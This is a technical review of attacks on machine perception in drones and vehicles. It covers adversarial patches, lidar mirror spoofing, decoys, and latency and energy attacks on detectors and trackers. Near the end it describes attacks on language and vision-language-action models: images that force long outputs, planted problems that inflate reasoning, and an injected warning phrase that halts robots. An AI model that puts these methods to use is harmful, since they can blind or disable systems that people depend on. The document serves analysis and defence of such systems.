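| Test | Speed limit read as the lowest | Speed limit read as the highest | Stop sign read as a speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, stationary | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Outdoors, stationary | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| Vehicle at 10 km/h | 99.4% | 93.7% | 96.3% |
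| Vehicle at 30 km/h | 98.0% | 90.0% | 84.5% |

The outdoor tests took place at about 1,000 lux, roughly the light of a heavily overcast day. In digital simulations with European signs, the attack caused a speed limit sign to be misclassified as the lowest limit 96 percent of the time in near darkness, 41 percent at 4,000 lux and under 5 percent at 5,000 lux. Direct sunlight is many times brighter than 5,000 lux. Making a detector miss a sign was easier, and still worked 85 percent of the time against YOLOv8 at 5,000 lux.

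A display can also produce near-infrared patterns. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, attacked traffic signs with a persistence-of-vision display, in which moving lights trace out a complete image. They report high success rates against 12 models, on two kinds of sign and at distances up to 20 metres. An operator can switch the pattern on remotely, so the sign can look normal to every camera until the chosen vehicle arrives. That range is enough to target a vehicle on a road, but most reconnaissance drones fly higher than 20 metres.

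Thermal cameras record heat, so printed ink patterns don't work against them. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fixed squares of aerogel, a very light insulating material, to the inside of ordinary-looking clothes. The squares block body heat and appear black to the camera. The attacker can choose only each square's position and rotation, yet a computed layout hid the wearer from YOLOv9 in 80.11 percent of cases indoors and 76.85 percent outdoors. Randomly placed squares did so in 26.53 and 23.03 percent of cases.

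The car test had no such comparison. This one shows that insulation alone accounts for about a quarter of the cases and that the calculation roughly triples the success rate. Zhu and colleagues designed the layout to work from every side, whereas a flat patch usually fails when viewed from more than about 50 degrees off straight on. The clothing is also easier to make than an earlier design from the same group, which took seven people fifteen days.

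Attackers can use heat sources as well as insulation. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks on vehicles, reports that a $5 board of small light bulbs lowered YOLOv3's average precision on pedestrians by 34.5 percent in recorded video. Another attack exploits the way thermal cameras stretch contrast to make small temperature differences visible, which can turn one small hot spot into a blob the size of an object. The survey reports that this method reduced precision by roughly 50 percent for pedestrian detection, and by 45 percent for systems that combine thermal and colour cameras.

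The second figure is a concern for anyone planning to add a thermal camera as a safeguard. Software that combines colour and thermal images often gives the thermal image more weight when the colour image is dark, so at night an attacker may have to fool only the thermal input.

### False echoes and altered radio signals

Lidar, which many ground vehicles carry, measures distance by timing a laser pulse's trip to an object and back. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) deceived a roof-mounted lidar with ordinary flat mirrors that cost about $60 in all. If a pulse hits a mirror 10 metres away, continues to a wall 5 metres from the mirror and returns by the same route, the lidar records an object 15 metres away. It calculates the object's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it places the object behind the mirror, where there may be only open road.

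A mirror can also be tilted to send the lidar's pulses up into the sky. No pulses return, so the lidar can't detect whatever is behind the mirror. Yahia and colleagues hid a traffic cone this way. They also traced the effects through the complete driving software of an experimental vehicle, where phantom obstacles caused unnecessary emergency braking. The attacker has to know the road and roughly where the lidar sits, but doesn't need to know anything about the model.

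A more elaborate method uses a roadside laser, synchronised with the lidar's scan, to insert false points or suppress real ones. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark that simulates such attacks, cites earlier work in which a laser inserted thousands of points per frame, enough to form the shape of an object. The attacker needs to know the lidar's scan pattern, which is public, but again doesn't need to know anything about the model. Both methods corrupt the measurement before it reaches any model, so a different detector would probably receive the same false object.

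Radio-signal classifiers, which identify what kind of transmission a receiver has picked up, are harder to attack from a distance. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020), a review of early research, gives the basic example of a small added signal that makes a classifier mistake one common way of encoding data for another. On a computer, the attacker adds this signal directly to a recording. When it is sent over the air, it weakens and shifts in phase on its way to the receiver, by amounts that change from moment to moment, and an attacker who does not allow for this may add only noise.

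Adesina and colleagues note two further obstacles for the attacker. The attacker usually cannot submit test signals and see how the classifier labels them, so the labels have to be inferred from how the other side's radios behave. An attack computed against a model that processes the signal as a sequence over time may also fail against one that processes its frequencies. However, an attacker with several antennas can strengthen the disturbance. This research was still at an early stage in 2020, so the review is better evidence of why the problem is hard than of how often an attack would succeed today.

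### Drawing in a drone that follows its target

A drone that follows a person relies on a tracker, which draws a box around the person in each frame. The drone flies so as to keep the box centred in the picture and at its original size, so it moves closer if the box shrinks. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploited this with an umbrella printed with a pattern. When the person opens the umbrella towards the drone, the box shrinks onto part of the pattern, and the drone moves closer.

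An object's width in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so if the pattern halves the width of the bounding box, a drone that started 12 metres away closes to 6 metres before the box returns to its original size. The best patterns draw the drone even closer, because at close range the camera resolves finer detail and the box shrinks again, onto a smaller part of the print.

In the white-box tests, the experimenters carried a home-built drone towards the umbrella by hand for safety, and stopped when the box had regained its original size. They printed this kind of progressive pattern for two tracking models, and the drone came within half a metre in every trial against both. Simpler patterns never brought it that close. They brought it within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in every trial, but some trials began within that range because the starting distances ran from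 6 to 12 metres.

Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones whose software they could not inspect, ten times each:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

With only ten flights, six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. This is still stronger evidence of a practical attack than the car patches, because the targets were finished products in flight and the attacker had no inside knowledge. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones crashed because they lack a check on the tracker's state that the DJI Mini 4 Pro has.

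Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and its pattern looked like a standing person. It falls somewhere between a patch and a decoy, since a small picture of a person resembles a real person farther away. Xie and colleagues also tried plain photographs of the person being followed. On recorded video, the photographs scored 36 percent on their main measure of success, and the progressive patterns scored 53.6 percent. With a new person in a new place, the scores fell to 12.6 percent for the photographs and 34 percent for the progressive patterns. Computing the pattern seems to help most when the attacker cannot predict the scene.

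A reconnaissance drone that stays far from everything could still have the same weakness if, like Scaleout's, it uses the size of a vehicle's bounding box to estimate its distance. A pattern that halved the box's size would double the estimated distance and put a real truck in the wrong place on the map, an error that averaging would not correct.

### Decoys and what they cost to shoot down

The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* divides deception into physical deception, which uses false positions and dummy equipment, and technical deception, which transmits signals that imitate those of real targets. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reports that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations.

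The best-known current examples are drones. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two unarmed types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, that Russia has sent against Ukraine alongside armed drones since 2024. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly back towards its source and makes a small, flimsy aircraft look enough like an armed Shahed for air defences to treat it as a threat. Maurin cites media reports that such decoys made up half of the swarms.

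He estimates that these decoys cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. If 100 drones arrive, half of them decoys, and the defender fires one $500,000 interceptor at each drone, the defender spends $25 million shooting down decoys that cost the attacker less than $500,000.

A cheap interceptor can reverse this result. Ukraine's Sting costs $2,500, according to Maurin, so at one Sting per decoy the defender spends $125,000 to destroy the same fifty decoys. If a decoy costs the full $10,000, the defender spends less than the attacker even if it takes three Stings to destroy each one. The decoys still use up interceptors and crews' attention, and a crew busy with a Gerbera may miss the Shahed behind it.

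An enemy would want to confuse a model that could tell decoys from armed drones, because such a model would save the defender money. In the example with the expensive interceptors, a classifier that recognised 80 percent of the decoys would save $20 million. But if it also dismissed 2 percent of the armed drones as decoys, one of the fifty would get through without anyone firing at it.

Maurin argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision as well as the enemy commander. He calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". The deception he did observe worked on human listeners rather than software. In January 2025, from a command post at Pokrovsk, he made a fake radio call pretending to be in a trench that either side might have held. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers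 coming out to check, apparently with a prisoner, which revealed who held the trench.

The Gerbera's record shows that a radar reflector can make air defences spend money, but it does not show that the reflector fools a trained classifier. Maurin has a commercial interest because he founded a company that develops decoys. That makes his caution on this point more credible, but his prices should have a second source before anyone uses them in a budget.

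### How long a deception lasts

| | Computed pattern | Decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | The model's weights, or a similar model and some luck | How the real object looks to the sensor |
| Cost | A large print or about $50 of equipment, plus computing and outdoor trials | Under $10,000 for a Gerbera or Parodiya |
| Effect on a human viewer | Usually little; the truck is still visible | Can deceive the person too |
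| What spoils it | New weights, or the wrong height or angle | A closer look, another sensor, or training on known fakes |

The materials for a patch cost very little. The main expense is obtaining the model and testing the printed patch outdoors. Du and colleagues could not try every combination of light and movement because field trials, including flight approval and staff, cost too much. An enemy has to repeat much of this work for each new model. A good decoy, by contrast, works on any model that has learned to recognise the object it imitates, so the cost of using decoys rises mainly with the number made.

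Decoys are easier for a model to learn because people can photograph a crashed Gerbera, measure its radar reflection and add both to the training data. Maurin expects that a new decoy may succeed at first, and that a system trained on confirmed examples will later label it as a fake. He adds that neither outcome is automatic. The enemy can then change the decoy's shape, reflector or flight path, which costs more than a coat of paint but far less than a missile.

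A patch that hides a truck leaves no such evidence, because the drone's records contain no detection to question. The defenders may find out only when someone reviews the video, or when a truck turns up where the map showed none. Some attacks in Winter and colleagues' benchmark were fragile, so routine retraining may weaken an undiscovered patch if its pattern depends on the model's exact weights. Retraining won't help much against a mirror, which works on the sensor.

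A decoy stays new to a drone without a link at least until someone loads an updated model onto the drone, even if headquarters identified the fake weeks ago. Teaching a model to ignore a known decoy isn't always safe, because an enemy who discovers that air defences let Gerberas pass has a good reason to put explosives in some of them.

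## How an input can exhaust the processor or the battery

An enemy can also disable a drone by giving its software too much to compute. Most published latency attacks exploit a stage whose running time depends on how many items reach it, such as candidate boxes, tracks or words of text. The attacker designs an input that produces far more of these items than a normal input of the same size. Gu and colleagues call this intermediate-work amplification in their survey. The detector's own pass takes nearly the same time for every image, so attackers concentrate on the stages after it.

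The survey puts the amplification factor of an attack input *x* into a formula:

AF(*x*) = *M*(*x*) / median of *M*(*x*₀)

*M* is whatever the tester measures, such as boxes, milliseconds or joules. The inputs *x*₀ are normal inputs run through the same model with the same settings, on the same hardware and under the same load. If the attacker made *x* by altering an existing picture, the tester divides by the result for the unaltered picture. The ratio is undefined when the normal value is zero, so if the tracker holds no tracks over an empty field and 40 under attack, the tester can report only the count of 40.

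### Phantom boxes in non-maximum suppression

To slow NMS, an attacker raises the scores of thousands of candidate boxes that contain nothing, so that they pass the confidence threshold. Chen, Chen and colleagues, in *Overload*, worked out what this costs. If *n* boxes enter NMS and *b* of them survive, their formula for the running time is:

*T* = *s*(*n*² + *bn*)

The constant *s* depends mainly on the hardware. Making every phantom box survive can at most double the time, because *b* can't exceed *n*, but doubling the number of boxes that enter roughly quadruples it. The attack therefore only raises the boxes' scores and doesn't try to stop them from overlapping. It makes most of its changes in empty parts of the picture, where there is room for more boxes.

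NMS never needs more than one comparison for each pair of boxes, so the number of comparisons grows at most with the square of *n*. The timings in *Overload* grew at roughly that rate, which is far less severe than the factorial worst case claimed in *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022).

Chen and colleagues tested YOLOv5s, a small detector, on a Jetson NX. Altering the images raised the average time per image from 23 to 230 milliseconds, which cut the rate from about 43 frames per second to 4. More than 90 percent of the altered images sent over 20,000 phantom boxes to NMS, out of a possible 25,200. The slowdown was smaller on larger processors. On an A100, a data-centre chip, the time rose from 16 to 54 milliseconds. Altering only a quarter of the frames still raised the average on the Jetson to 81 milliseconds.

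The slowdown requires a very large number of boxes. The Jetson took only 18.7 milliseconds to process one altered picture that produced 4,098 boxes, against a normal median of 16.4. Fixed overheads mask the time NMS takes until the count is well into the thousands. Even unaltered photographs with more than 200 candidates stayed within about half a millisecond of the median. Real crowding is therefore unlikely to slow NMS much on this board, although it may still burden the tracker.

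The small reconnaissance drone's detector gives it some protection. YOLOv8 has 8,400 candidates, a third of YOLOv5's maximum, so its worst case needs a ninth as many comparisons. Timings for YOLOv5n, an even smaller detector, allow a rough estimate of the delay. YOLOv5n normally took a median of 11.5 milliseconds, but it took 14.7 milliseconds on a picture with 5,893 boxes and 22.6 on one with 11,925, so 8,400 boxes might add between 3 and 11 milliseconds. That is far less than a tenfold slowdown, but it could use up the drone's slack of about 3 milliseconds.

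*Overload* needs a new calculation for each picture, which is impractical on live video. Shapira and colleagues instead computed one fixed pattern and added it to every frame. They ran YOLOv5s on a laptop graphics processor, and the amplification factor of their strongest pattern depended heavily on what they measured:

| Measure | Normal | Under attack | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes entering NMS, street pictures | 80 | 19,200 | 240 |
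| NMS time, street pictures | 2.2 ms | 37.1 ms | 17 |
| Whole frame, driving video | 24.7 ms | 62.2 ms | 2.5 |

The last row corresponds to a drop from about 40 frames per second to 16. Shapira and colleagues call this a 251 percent increase in running time, but each frame takes 2.5 times as long to process, which is an increase of about 150 percent.

With this pattern, the detector found only 18 percent of the objects it had found before. A weaker pattern sent 9,000 boxes to NMS and preserved 77 percent of the detections. It put the phantoms near the sides of the picture, where street scenes have few cars. On a collection of varied photographs, where objects can be anywhere, the same settings produced only 3,000 boxes. When a drone looks straight down, no part of its picture is reliably empty, so an attacker may find it hard to slow its detector without also disturbing real detections.

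The strongest pattern did not slow other versions of YOLO. When Shapira and colleagues tried it on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, almost no boxes entered NMS. But those detectors found only 10 and 5 percent of the original objects, so the pattern still hid most objects from them. A pattern computed against all three versions together sent more than 11,000 boxes to NMS in each. An enemy who has narrowed the drone's detector to a few candidates may therefore not need to know which one it is.

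In both studies, the attacker changed pixels after the camera had recorded them, which an enemy outside the drone can't do. EVADE, a later re-test, also questions how much these attacks slow realistic systems.

### Phantom tracks that outlive the frame

NMS processes each frame separately, while the tracker keeps data from earlier frames. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) exploits this stored data to build up the processing workload over many frames.

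The attack divides the picture into regions. Phantom boxes appear in one region for long enough to start new tracks, then vanish and appear in the next. The new boxes match none of the old tracks, so the tracker opens more while it still holds the old ones. Shortly before the old tracks expire, phantoms reappear in the original region, and the tracker matches them to those tracks and resets the countdown. The number of tracks keeps growing even though no single frame contains an unusual number of boxes for this attack.

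An input can still overload the tracker when the software limits detections per frame. Suppose the software passes at most 500 detections per frame to the tracker, which keeps an unmatched track for 30 frames. The tracker can then accumulate about 500 × 30 = 15,000 tracks. It compares each track with each new detection, which takes about 15,000 × 500 = 7.5 million comparisons per frame, whereas a normal scene with 20 tracks and 20 detections needs 400.

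With at most *D* detections per frame and a retention time of *R* frames, the pool can reach *RD* tracks, which requires up to *RD*² comparisons. Halving the retention time halves this maximum, while halving the detection limit cuts it to a quarter.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, measured what happens under those limits while testing a defence. They used a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful relative of the small drone's module, with a detector called YOLOX-S and a widely used tracker called ByteTrack. These are the results for a video of pedestrians with the defence switched off:

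| Measure | Normal | Under attack | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tracks in the pool | 20.5 | 1,677.7 | 82 |
| Average tracking time | 3.27 ms | 139.90 ms | 43 |
| Whole-frame time that 99% of frames stay within | 41.4 ms | 190.9 ms | 4.6 |

The pool reached only about a ninth of its theoretical size, but that was enough to slow the tracker by a factor of 43. The frame slowed much less because tracking normally takes only about 8 percent of the time. If a stage takes a share *p* of a normal frame and slows by a factor *k*, the frame slows by a factor of 1 + *p*(*k* − 1), which is 4.5 for *p* = 0.083 and *k* = 43.

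The test conditions favored the attacker. Gu and colleagues put no limit on how much the attack could change the pixels, and they calculated the changes separately for each pair of frames in 220 steps. Even so, the attack failed on one of seven videos, where the pool grew only from 41.5 to 50.2 tracks. That video had the most real tracks, but we can't tell from one case whether crowding was the reason.

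According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the attack also cut the tracker's score on a standard measure, where 100 is perfect, from 57.19 to 1.08. A defender who looked at the tracks would therefore quickly notice a problem.

Ma and colleagues report larger effects on desktop graphics processors. On average across four trackers, two datasets and three processors, tracking time increased by 454 times its normal value and the total time per frame by 28 times. Much of the increase in tracking time comes from one tracker on one dataset. Without its three results, one per processor, the average increase is about 210 times.

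They also tested how the delays would affect a car by inserting the measured delays into Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator, with ten runs of each case. The car crashed in 95 percent of runs on average, against roughly 30 percent with earlier attacks aimed at the detector, and never crashed without an attack. The crash rate is more relevant to an unmanned ground vehicle than to a reconnaissance drone well above the ground, which has much more time to recover than a car at a junction.

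When the pattern leaves the camera's view, the phantom tracks stay in the pool for up to 30 more frames. The phantom detections disappear immediately, so the number of comparisons, which is the product of tracks and detections, falls at once. With 1,678 tracks and 20 real detections, the tracker makes about 34,000 comparisons, which is far more than normal but a small fraction of the number under attack.

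Some evidence suggests that such an attack can work through a real camera. *SlowPerception* (2024) describes a test in which a projector cast the pattern into driving scenes while a camera filmed from the position of the car under attack. The delay averaged 2.5 seconds, shorter than with digital changes, and the pool averaged 1,918 tracks. DetStorm is a similar projector attack. Both depend on getting enough light onto a surface in view, which is much easier in front of a car at night than under a drone at midday.

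### Removing NMS moves the work to the tracker

Several newer detectors don't use NMS. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 learn to give each object a single box, while RT-DETR always makes 300 predictions and learns to assign one to each object. All three take the same time however many objects they report. A team might reasonably choose one to rule out phantom-box attacks.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, found that this protects the detector but not the system as a whole. Their attack raises the number of reported objects and spreads them across the picture. Four phantom boxes almost on top of each other may become one track, whereas four boxes far apart become four tracks, which take more computation. On a Jetson AGX Orin, detector time stayed within 1 percent of normal in every test, but the tracker slowed down.

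They computed one fixed pattern for each detector and strength, then tested it on 593 frames of driving video that they had kept out of the calculation. The small pattern changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, which a person can't see. The large one changed it by up to 32. The table gives the time for detection and tracking together as a multiple of normal, with frames counted as late after 33 milliseconds:

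| Detector | Tracker | Small pattern | Large pattern | Late frames, large pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-n | ByteTrack | 1.47 | 6.90 | 62% |
| YOLOv10-n | OC-SORT | 2.11 | 13.54 | 100% |
| YOLO26-n | ByteTrack | 1.18 | 3.10 | 0% |
| YOLO26-n | OC-SORT | 1.37 | 5.09 | 72% |
| RT-DETR-l | ByteTrack | 1.09 | 1.90 | 26% |
| RT-DETR-l | OC-SORT | 1.11 | 2.19 | 78% |

With ByteTrack, the small pattern raised the time to between 1.09 and 1.47 times normal. The small pattern made no frames late with either of these trackers. The 13.54 figure comes from a much more extreme test, which used the large pattern and the slower tracker, OC-SORT.

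A larger relative slowdown did not always make more frames late. YOLO26 with ByteTrack took 3.10 times as long as normal and still met every deadline, while RT-DETR with OC-SORT took 2.19 times as long and missed 78 percent of its deadlines. RT-DETR is normally slower, so it has less time to spare before each deadline.

RT-DETR makes a fixed 300 predictions, whereas YOLOv10 has 8,400 places where a phantom can appear, and the smaller number helps protect RT-DETR in sparse scenes. But even without an attack, RT-DETR output about 23 objects per frame in these videos, compared with 6 for YOLOv10. In one set of runs, the small pattern raised RT-DETR's count to 65, more than that of either YOLO model, and tracking time more than doubled. A detector's normal output in the scenes where it will be used therefore matters as much as its design.

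A drone's tracker may need to correct for the movement of its own camera. BoT-SORT, another tracker in the tests, does this by comparing successive images, which took about 12 to 21 milliseconds regardless of the number of objects. With the correction off, an attack made tracking take 3.08 times as long as normal on average, while the same detections made it take only 1.23 times as long with the correction on. The ratio fell because the attack added a similar number of milliseconds to a larger total. On a tight schedule, those added milliseconds matter more than the ratio.

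Gu and colleagues timed the detector and tracker running one after the other. If a drone runs them in parallel, with the tracker working on one frame while the detector processes the next, the frame rate falls only once the tracker is slower than the detector. Beyond that point, the loss can be greater than one would expect from these figures. Their attacker was again inside the system, changing pixels between the camera and the detector. They leave printed or projected versions of the attack to later work.

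### Draining the battery

A processor that spends longer on each frame generally uses more energy, so the attacks above also shorten battery life somewhat. Other researchers have tried to increase energy use directly, starting with sponge examples, inputs designed to maximise the energy or time a model needs, which Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2021. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, sponge examples often increased both about 30-fold in language models, and one attack increased an online translation service's response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

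Most of that increase came from longer texts. A second mechanism also applies to images. Many of the values that pass between a network's layers are zero, and some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An input that leaves fewer zeros reduces that saving. The effect on image models has been small. A later study measured an energy increase of at most about 3 percent on the image classifiers it tested and could not reproduce the original results. Ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip scattered zeros. Shapira and colleagues tried the method on YOLO before turning to NMS, but it failed because most of the network's values were already nonzero.

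A 3 percent increase in the computer's power draw barely affects a flying drone. Suppose the drone needs 200 watts to stay in the air and its computer draws 25. The increase adds 0.75 watts, which shortens a 30-minute flight by about 6 seconds. Even an attack that pushed the computer from an average of 12 watts to its 25-watt setting would shorten the flight by less than two minutes. An unattended sensor has no motors, so computing can account for most of its energy use. If it does, doubling the energy per reading nearly halves the sensor's life.

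An attacker who can interfere with training may be able to waste more energy than one who controls only the input. In simulations of a chip that skips zeros, an attacker who controlled 5 to 15 percent of the training updates raised the finished model's energy use by up to 1.57 times, while accuracy changed by no more than 3 percentage points. The model then uses extra energy on every input, including harmless ones.

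Spiking neural networks are more exposed because their energy use depends directly on the input. Their neurons stay silent until they have received enough signals, then fire a brief pulse, or spike. On chips built for these networks, a neuron that doesn't fire uses almost no energy. This suits event cameras, which report only changes in brightness, and sensors that must run for months.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, attacked three spiking neural networks, which recognised handwritten digits, spoken digits and hand gestures. They counted synaptic operations, each of which is the delivery of a spike from one neuron to another. When they calculated the attack separately for each input, the count rose to between 1.5 and 2.6 times normal, and at least 98 percent of predictions stayed the same. But the calculation took about four minutes per gesture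 on a data-centre chip, according to the survey, which is far too slow for a live sensor.

A single fixed mask took about a minute to compute and worked on every later input. It was much weaker, raising the count to between 1.09 and 1.24 times normal. It was also easier to notice, because accuracy fell by 5.6 to 10.35 percentage points. Raptis and Stratigopoulos suggest that an attacker could deliver the mask with a fixed light in front of an event camera or through tampered sensor software, but they tested neither.

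They then estimated the energy use from published figures for Intel's Loihi chip, without measuring it on the chip. For the gesture network, the mask added about 0.8 millijoules per reading to the normal 9. At one reading per second, this adds about 7 watt-hours a year, which a drone battery weighing 27 to 78 grams could supply. An operator might have to change a sensor's battery a few weeks early each year, which is a nuisance if the sensor is behind enemy lines, but the attack would not disable the sensor quickly.

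### Networks that can stop early

A multi-exit network has several output points along its length and saves time by returning an answer at the first one whose confidence is high enough. An easy picture may need only a third of the layers, while a difficult one goes through them all.

An attack called DeepSloth lowers the network's confidence at each early exit so that the network keeps computing. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports that it removed 90 to 100 percent of the benefit of early exits. When the attacker knew the model, accuracy also fell by 75 to 99 percent, which made the attack noticeable.

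In one test, the first part of a network ran on a small device and the rest ran in the cloud. DeepSloth forced at least 96 percent of inputs to continue to the cloud, which raised the average time from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds on one set of images and from 7.4 to about 11 on another. Processing took 22 times as long on the first set but only 1.5 times as long on the second, because the first set had been much faster before the attack. A disconnected device with a network split this way could not finish processing those inputs.

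Other efficient image models discard unimportant parts of a picture while processing it. An attack called SlowFormer used a patch covering as little as 2 percent of the image to push three such models towards their maximum computation. A patch that small seems easier to apply to a real object than a change to every pixel, although the survey lists no physical test of it.

The most any of these attacks can do is make the network run in full. If a network averages 10 milliseconds with early exits and takes 25 without them, an attack can slow it by a factor of at most 2.5. If a team plans its schedule and battery around the full 25 milliseconds, an attack removes the savings from early exits but doesn't cause a missed deadline.

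### Forcing a language model to keep writing

The small reconnaissance drone has no language model, but a larger aircraft or ground vehicle might use one to interpret orders, or use a vision-language model to describe camera images. These models generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stop when they produce a special end marker. An attacker who delays that marker makes the model keep generating tokens.

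An attack called Verbose Images alters pictures so that vision-language models give longer answers, which take more time to produce. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports that it made the answers of four models about eight times as long on average. On one of the two image collections, running time rose by about 2 times for one model and 24 times for another. A different attack, which had no access to the model's internals, had a much smaller effect, lengthening answers by at most 128 percent and running time by at most 115 percent. For models that process video, a fixed patch on the picture increased running time by more than 15 times.

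Text can have the same effect. In tests on translation models, changing a single character or token raised running time on an ordinary processor by 85 to 3,153 percent. On a mobile device, translating the altered sentences used more than 30 times as much battery as translating normal ones. An attacker can also target models that reason at length before answering, by planting a difficult but irrelevant problem in text the model will read. The model works through the problem and may still give the right answer, but only after up to 46 times the usual amount of reasoning. A vehicle whose model reads captured documents or messages from outside would be exposed to this attack.

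The amplification factor often depends more on the defender's settings than on the attack. Suppose an onboard model writes 10 tokens per second and normally answers in 30 tokens, which takes 3 seconds. With an output limit of 600 tokens, an attacker can make it write for a minute, 20 times as long as normal, while a limit of 60 would cut the same attack to 6 seconds, twice as long as normal. Of 1,455 public translation models examined in one study, 1,370 had an output limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical sentence needs.

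### Robots that freeze or halt

A robot can also fail to act even when its processor is no busier than usual. Some robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into movements. An attack called FreezeVLA uses one altered image to make such a model stop responding to all further instructions. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports an average success rate for the attack of 76.2 percent across three models and four sets of tasks.

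In Semantic-DoS, an attacker injects a phrase of one to five tokens into a robot's audio channel instead of altering an image. The phrase sounds like a safety warning, so the robot stops to protect the people around it. The attack succeeded in up to 98.3 percent of cases.

The survey doesn't count either of these as a latency attack, because neither showed an increase in computation. A timer on the processor wouldn't detect them, and a limit on boxes, tracks or tokens wouldn't stop them. The operator has to check whether the robot is carrying out its task. Disabling the protective stop would defeat Semantic-DoS, but the robot would then keep moving when someone shouted a real warning.

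## Measuring whether an attack matters on the real device

A team deciding whether to fly a drone needs to know whether an attack will make results arrive late and whether late results will spoil the mission. The team can't determine either just from knowing that the attack makes the tracker 43 times slower, because both depend on the whole device. The same attack can therefore ruin one drone's mission without affecting another's.

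### Slack and tardiness

For each frame, let *d* be the deadline and *f* the moment when the result is ready. Then:

slack = *d* − *f*

tardiness = max(0, *f* − *d*)

With a deadline of 33 milliseconds, a frame that takes 39 milliseconds has a slack of −6 milliseconds and a tardiness of 6 milliseconds. Average slack can hide a few very late frames among many early ones. Total tardiness avoids this because early frames add zero to it.

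An attack on a stage that normally takes little time has to slow it a great deal to make the frame late. Suppose a frame normally takes *T* milliseconds, has to be ready within *D*, and spends a share *p* of its time in the stage under attack. If the stages run one after another and the others take as long as usual, the survey by Gu and colleagues shows that the frame is late only if the stage slows by a factor greater than:

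1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*p*

The small reconnaissance drone takes 30 milliseconds to process a frame and has 33 milliseconds available. If NMS accounts for 1 of those 30 milliseconds, it has to take more than 4 times as long before a frame is late. If the detector's pass accounts for 25, a slowdown of just over 12 percent is enough to make a frame late. An attacker's image can hardly change how long that pass takes, but heat can. If a hot chip makes every step take 10 percent longer, processing a frame takes the full 33 milliseconds, which leaves no slack even without an attack.

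Existing limits may keep the factor below the threshold. YOLOv8 sends at most 8,400 boxes to NMS, so if the drone's board can process 8,400 boxes in under 4 milliseconds, no picture can make a frame late through NMS alone. However, a limit can replace delay with lost data. In tests of the AESOP attack on a chain of several models, defenders who used limits had to either accept a collapse in throughput or discard 96.7 percent of the data. A tester who counts only late results would miss the discarded data.

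### After the deadline

The harm from a late result depends on what the software does with it. At 20 metres per second, the drone flies 12 centimetres in 6 milliseconds. Scaleout reports one to two metres of position error for its drone, so using a result that is 6 milliseconds late makes the map barely worse. If the software discards every late result, the same delay leaves the map empty for as long as the attack lasts. If the drone turns for home after ten late frames in a row, an attack lasting a third of a second ends the sortie.

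Delay can also outlast the attack. Suppose an attack raises the processing time from 30 to 50 milliseconds per frame for 3 seconds, and the software processes every frame in order. The camera records 90 frames in that time and the drone processes 60, so 30 are waiting when the attack stops. The drone can then process 33.3 frames per second while the camera records 30, so it needs 9 seconds to catch up. If it normally took 20 milliseconds per frame, it would catch up in 1.5 seconds. A drone that always drops old frames and processes the newest one has no queue to clear, although its tracker may still hold phantom tracks.

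When several tasks share a processor that is already nearly full, a modest attack can cause long waits for all of them. Gu and colleagues' GateDrain attack raised demand on a shared cloud service 2.16-fold. The 99th-percentile response time for ordinary requests rose 2.26- to 12.8-fold, depending on how the requests arrived. A drone's board is much simpler than a cloud service, but mapping, detection and steering may compete for it in a similar way.

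### 188 times the boxes, 2.7 times the delay

*Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, by Xia, Gao and Shi, gives enough figures to trace an attack from the bounding boxes it produces to its effect on the deadline. The attack, Groundswell, adds one fixed pattern to the top and bottom of every frame. It leaves the middle band unchanged because most objects in driving scenes appear there. A wider middle band preserves more real detections but leaves less room for phantom detections.

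They ran it on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card:

| Detector | Version of the attack | Boxes entering NMS | NMS time | Whole-frame time | Real detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | None | 101 | 1.7 ms | 15.2 ms | 100% |
| YOLOv5s | Strongest | 19,000 | 30.7 ms | 41.4 ms | 18.1% |
| YOLOv5s | Intermediate | 17,300 | 23.8 ms | 38.4 ms | 38.2% |
| YOLOv5s | Stealthiest | 13,000 | 11.6 ms | 24.0 ms | 64.3% |
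| YOLOv8s | None | 52 | 1.5 ms | 12.8 ms | 100% |
| YOLOv8s | Strongest | 6,400 | 5.2 ms | 18.2 ms | 21.2% |
| YOLOv8s | Stealthiest | 4,400 | 3.7 ms | 14.2 ms | 69.6% |

On YOLOv5s, the strongest version of the attack multiplied the number of boxes by 188, NMS time by 18 and total frame time by 2.7 (a 172 percent increase). These figures come from Xia and colleagues' measurements, but their text reports larger increases of more than 300-fold in boxes and roughly 250 percent in time.

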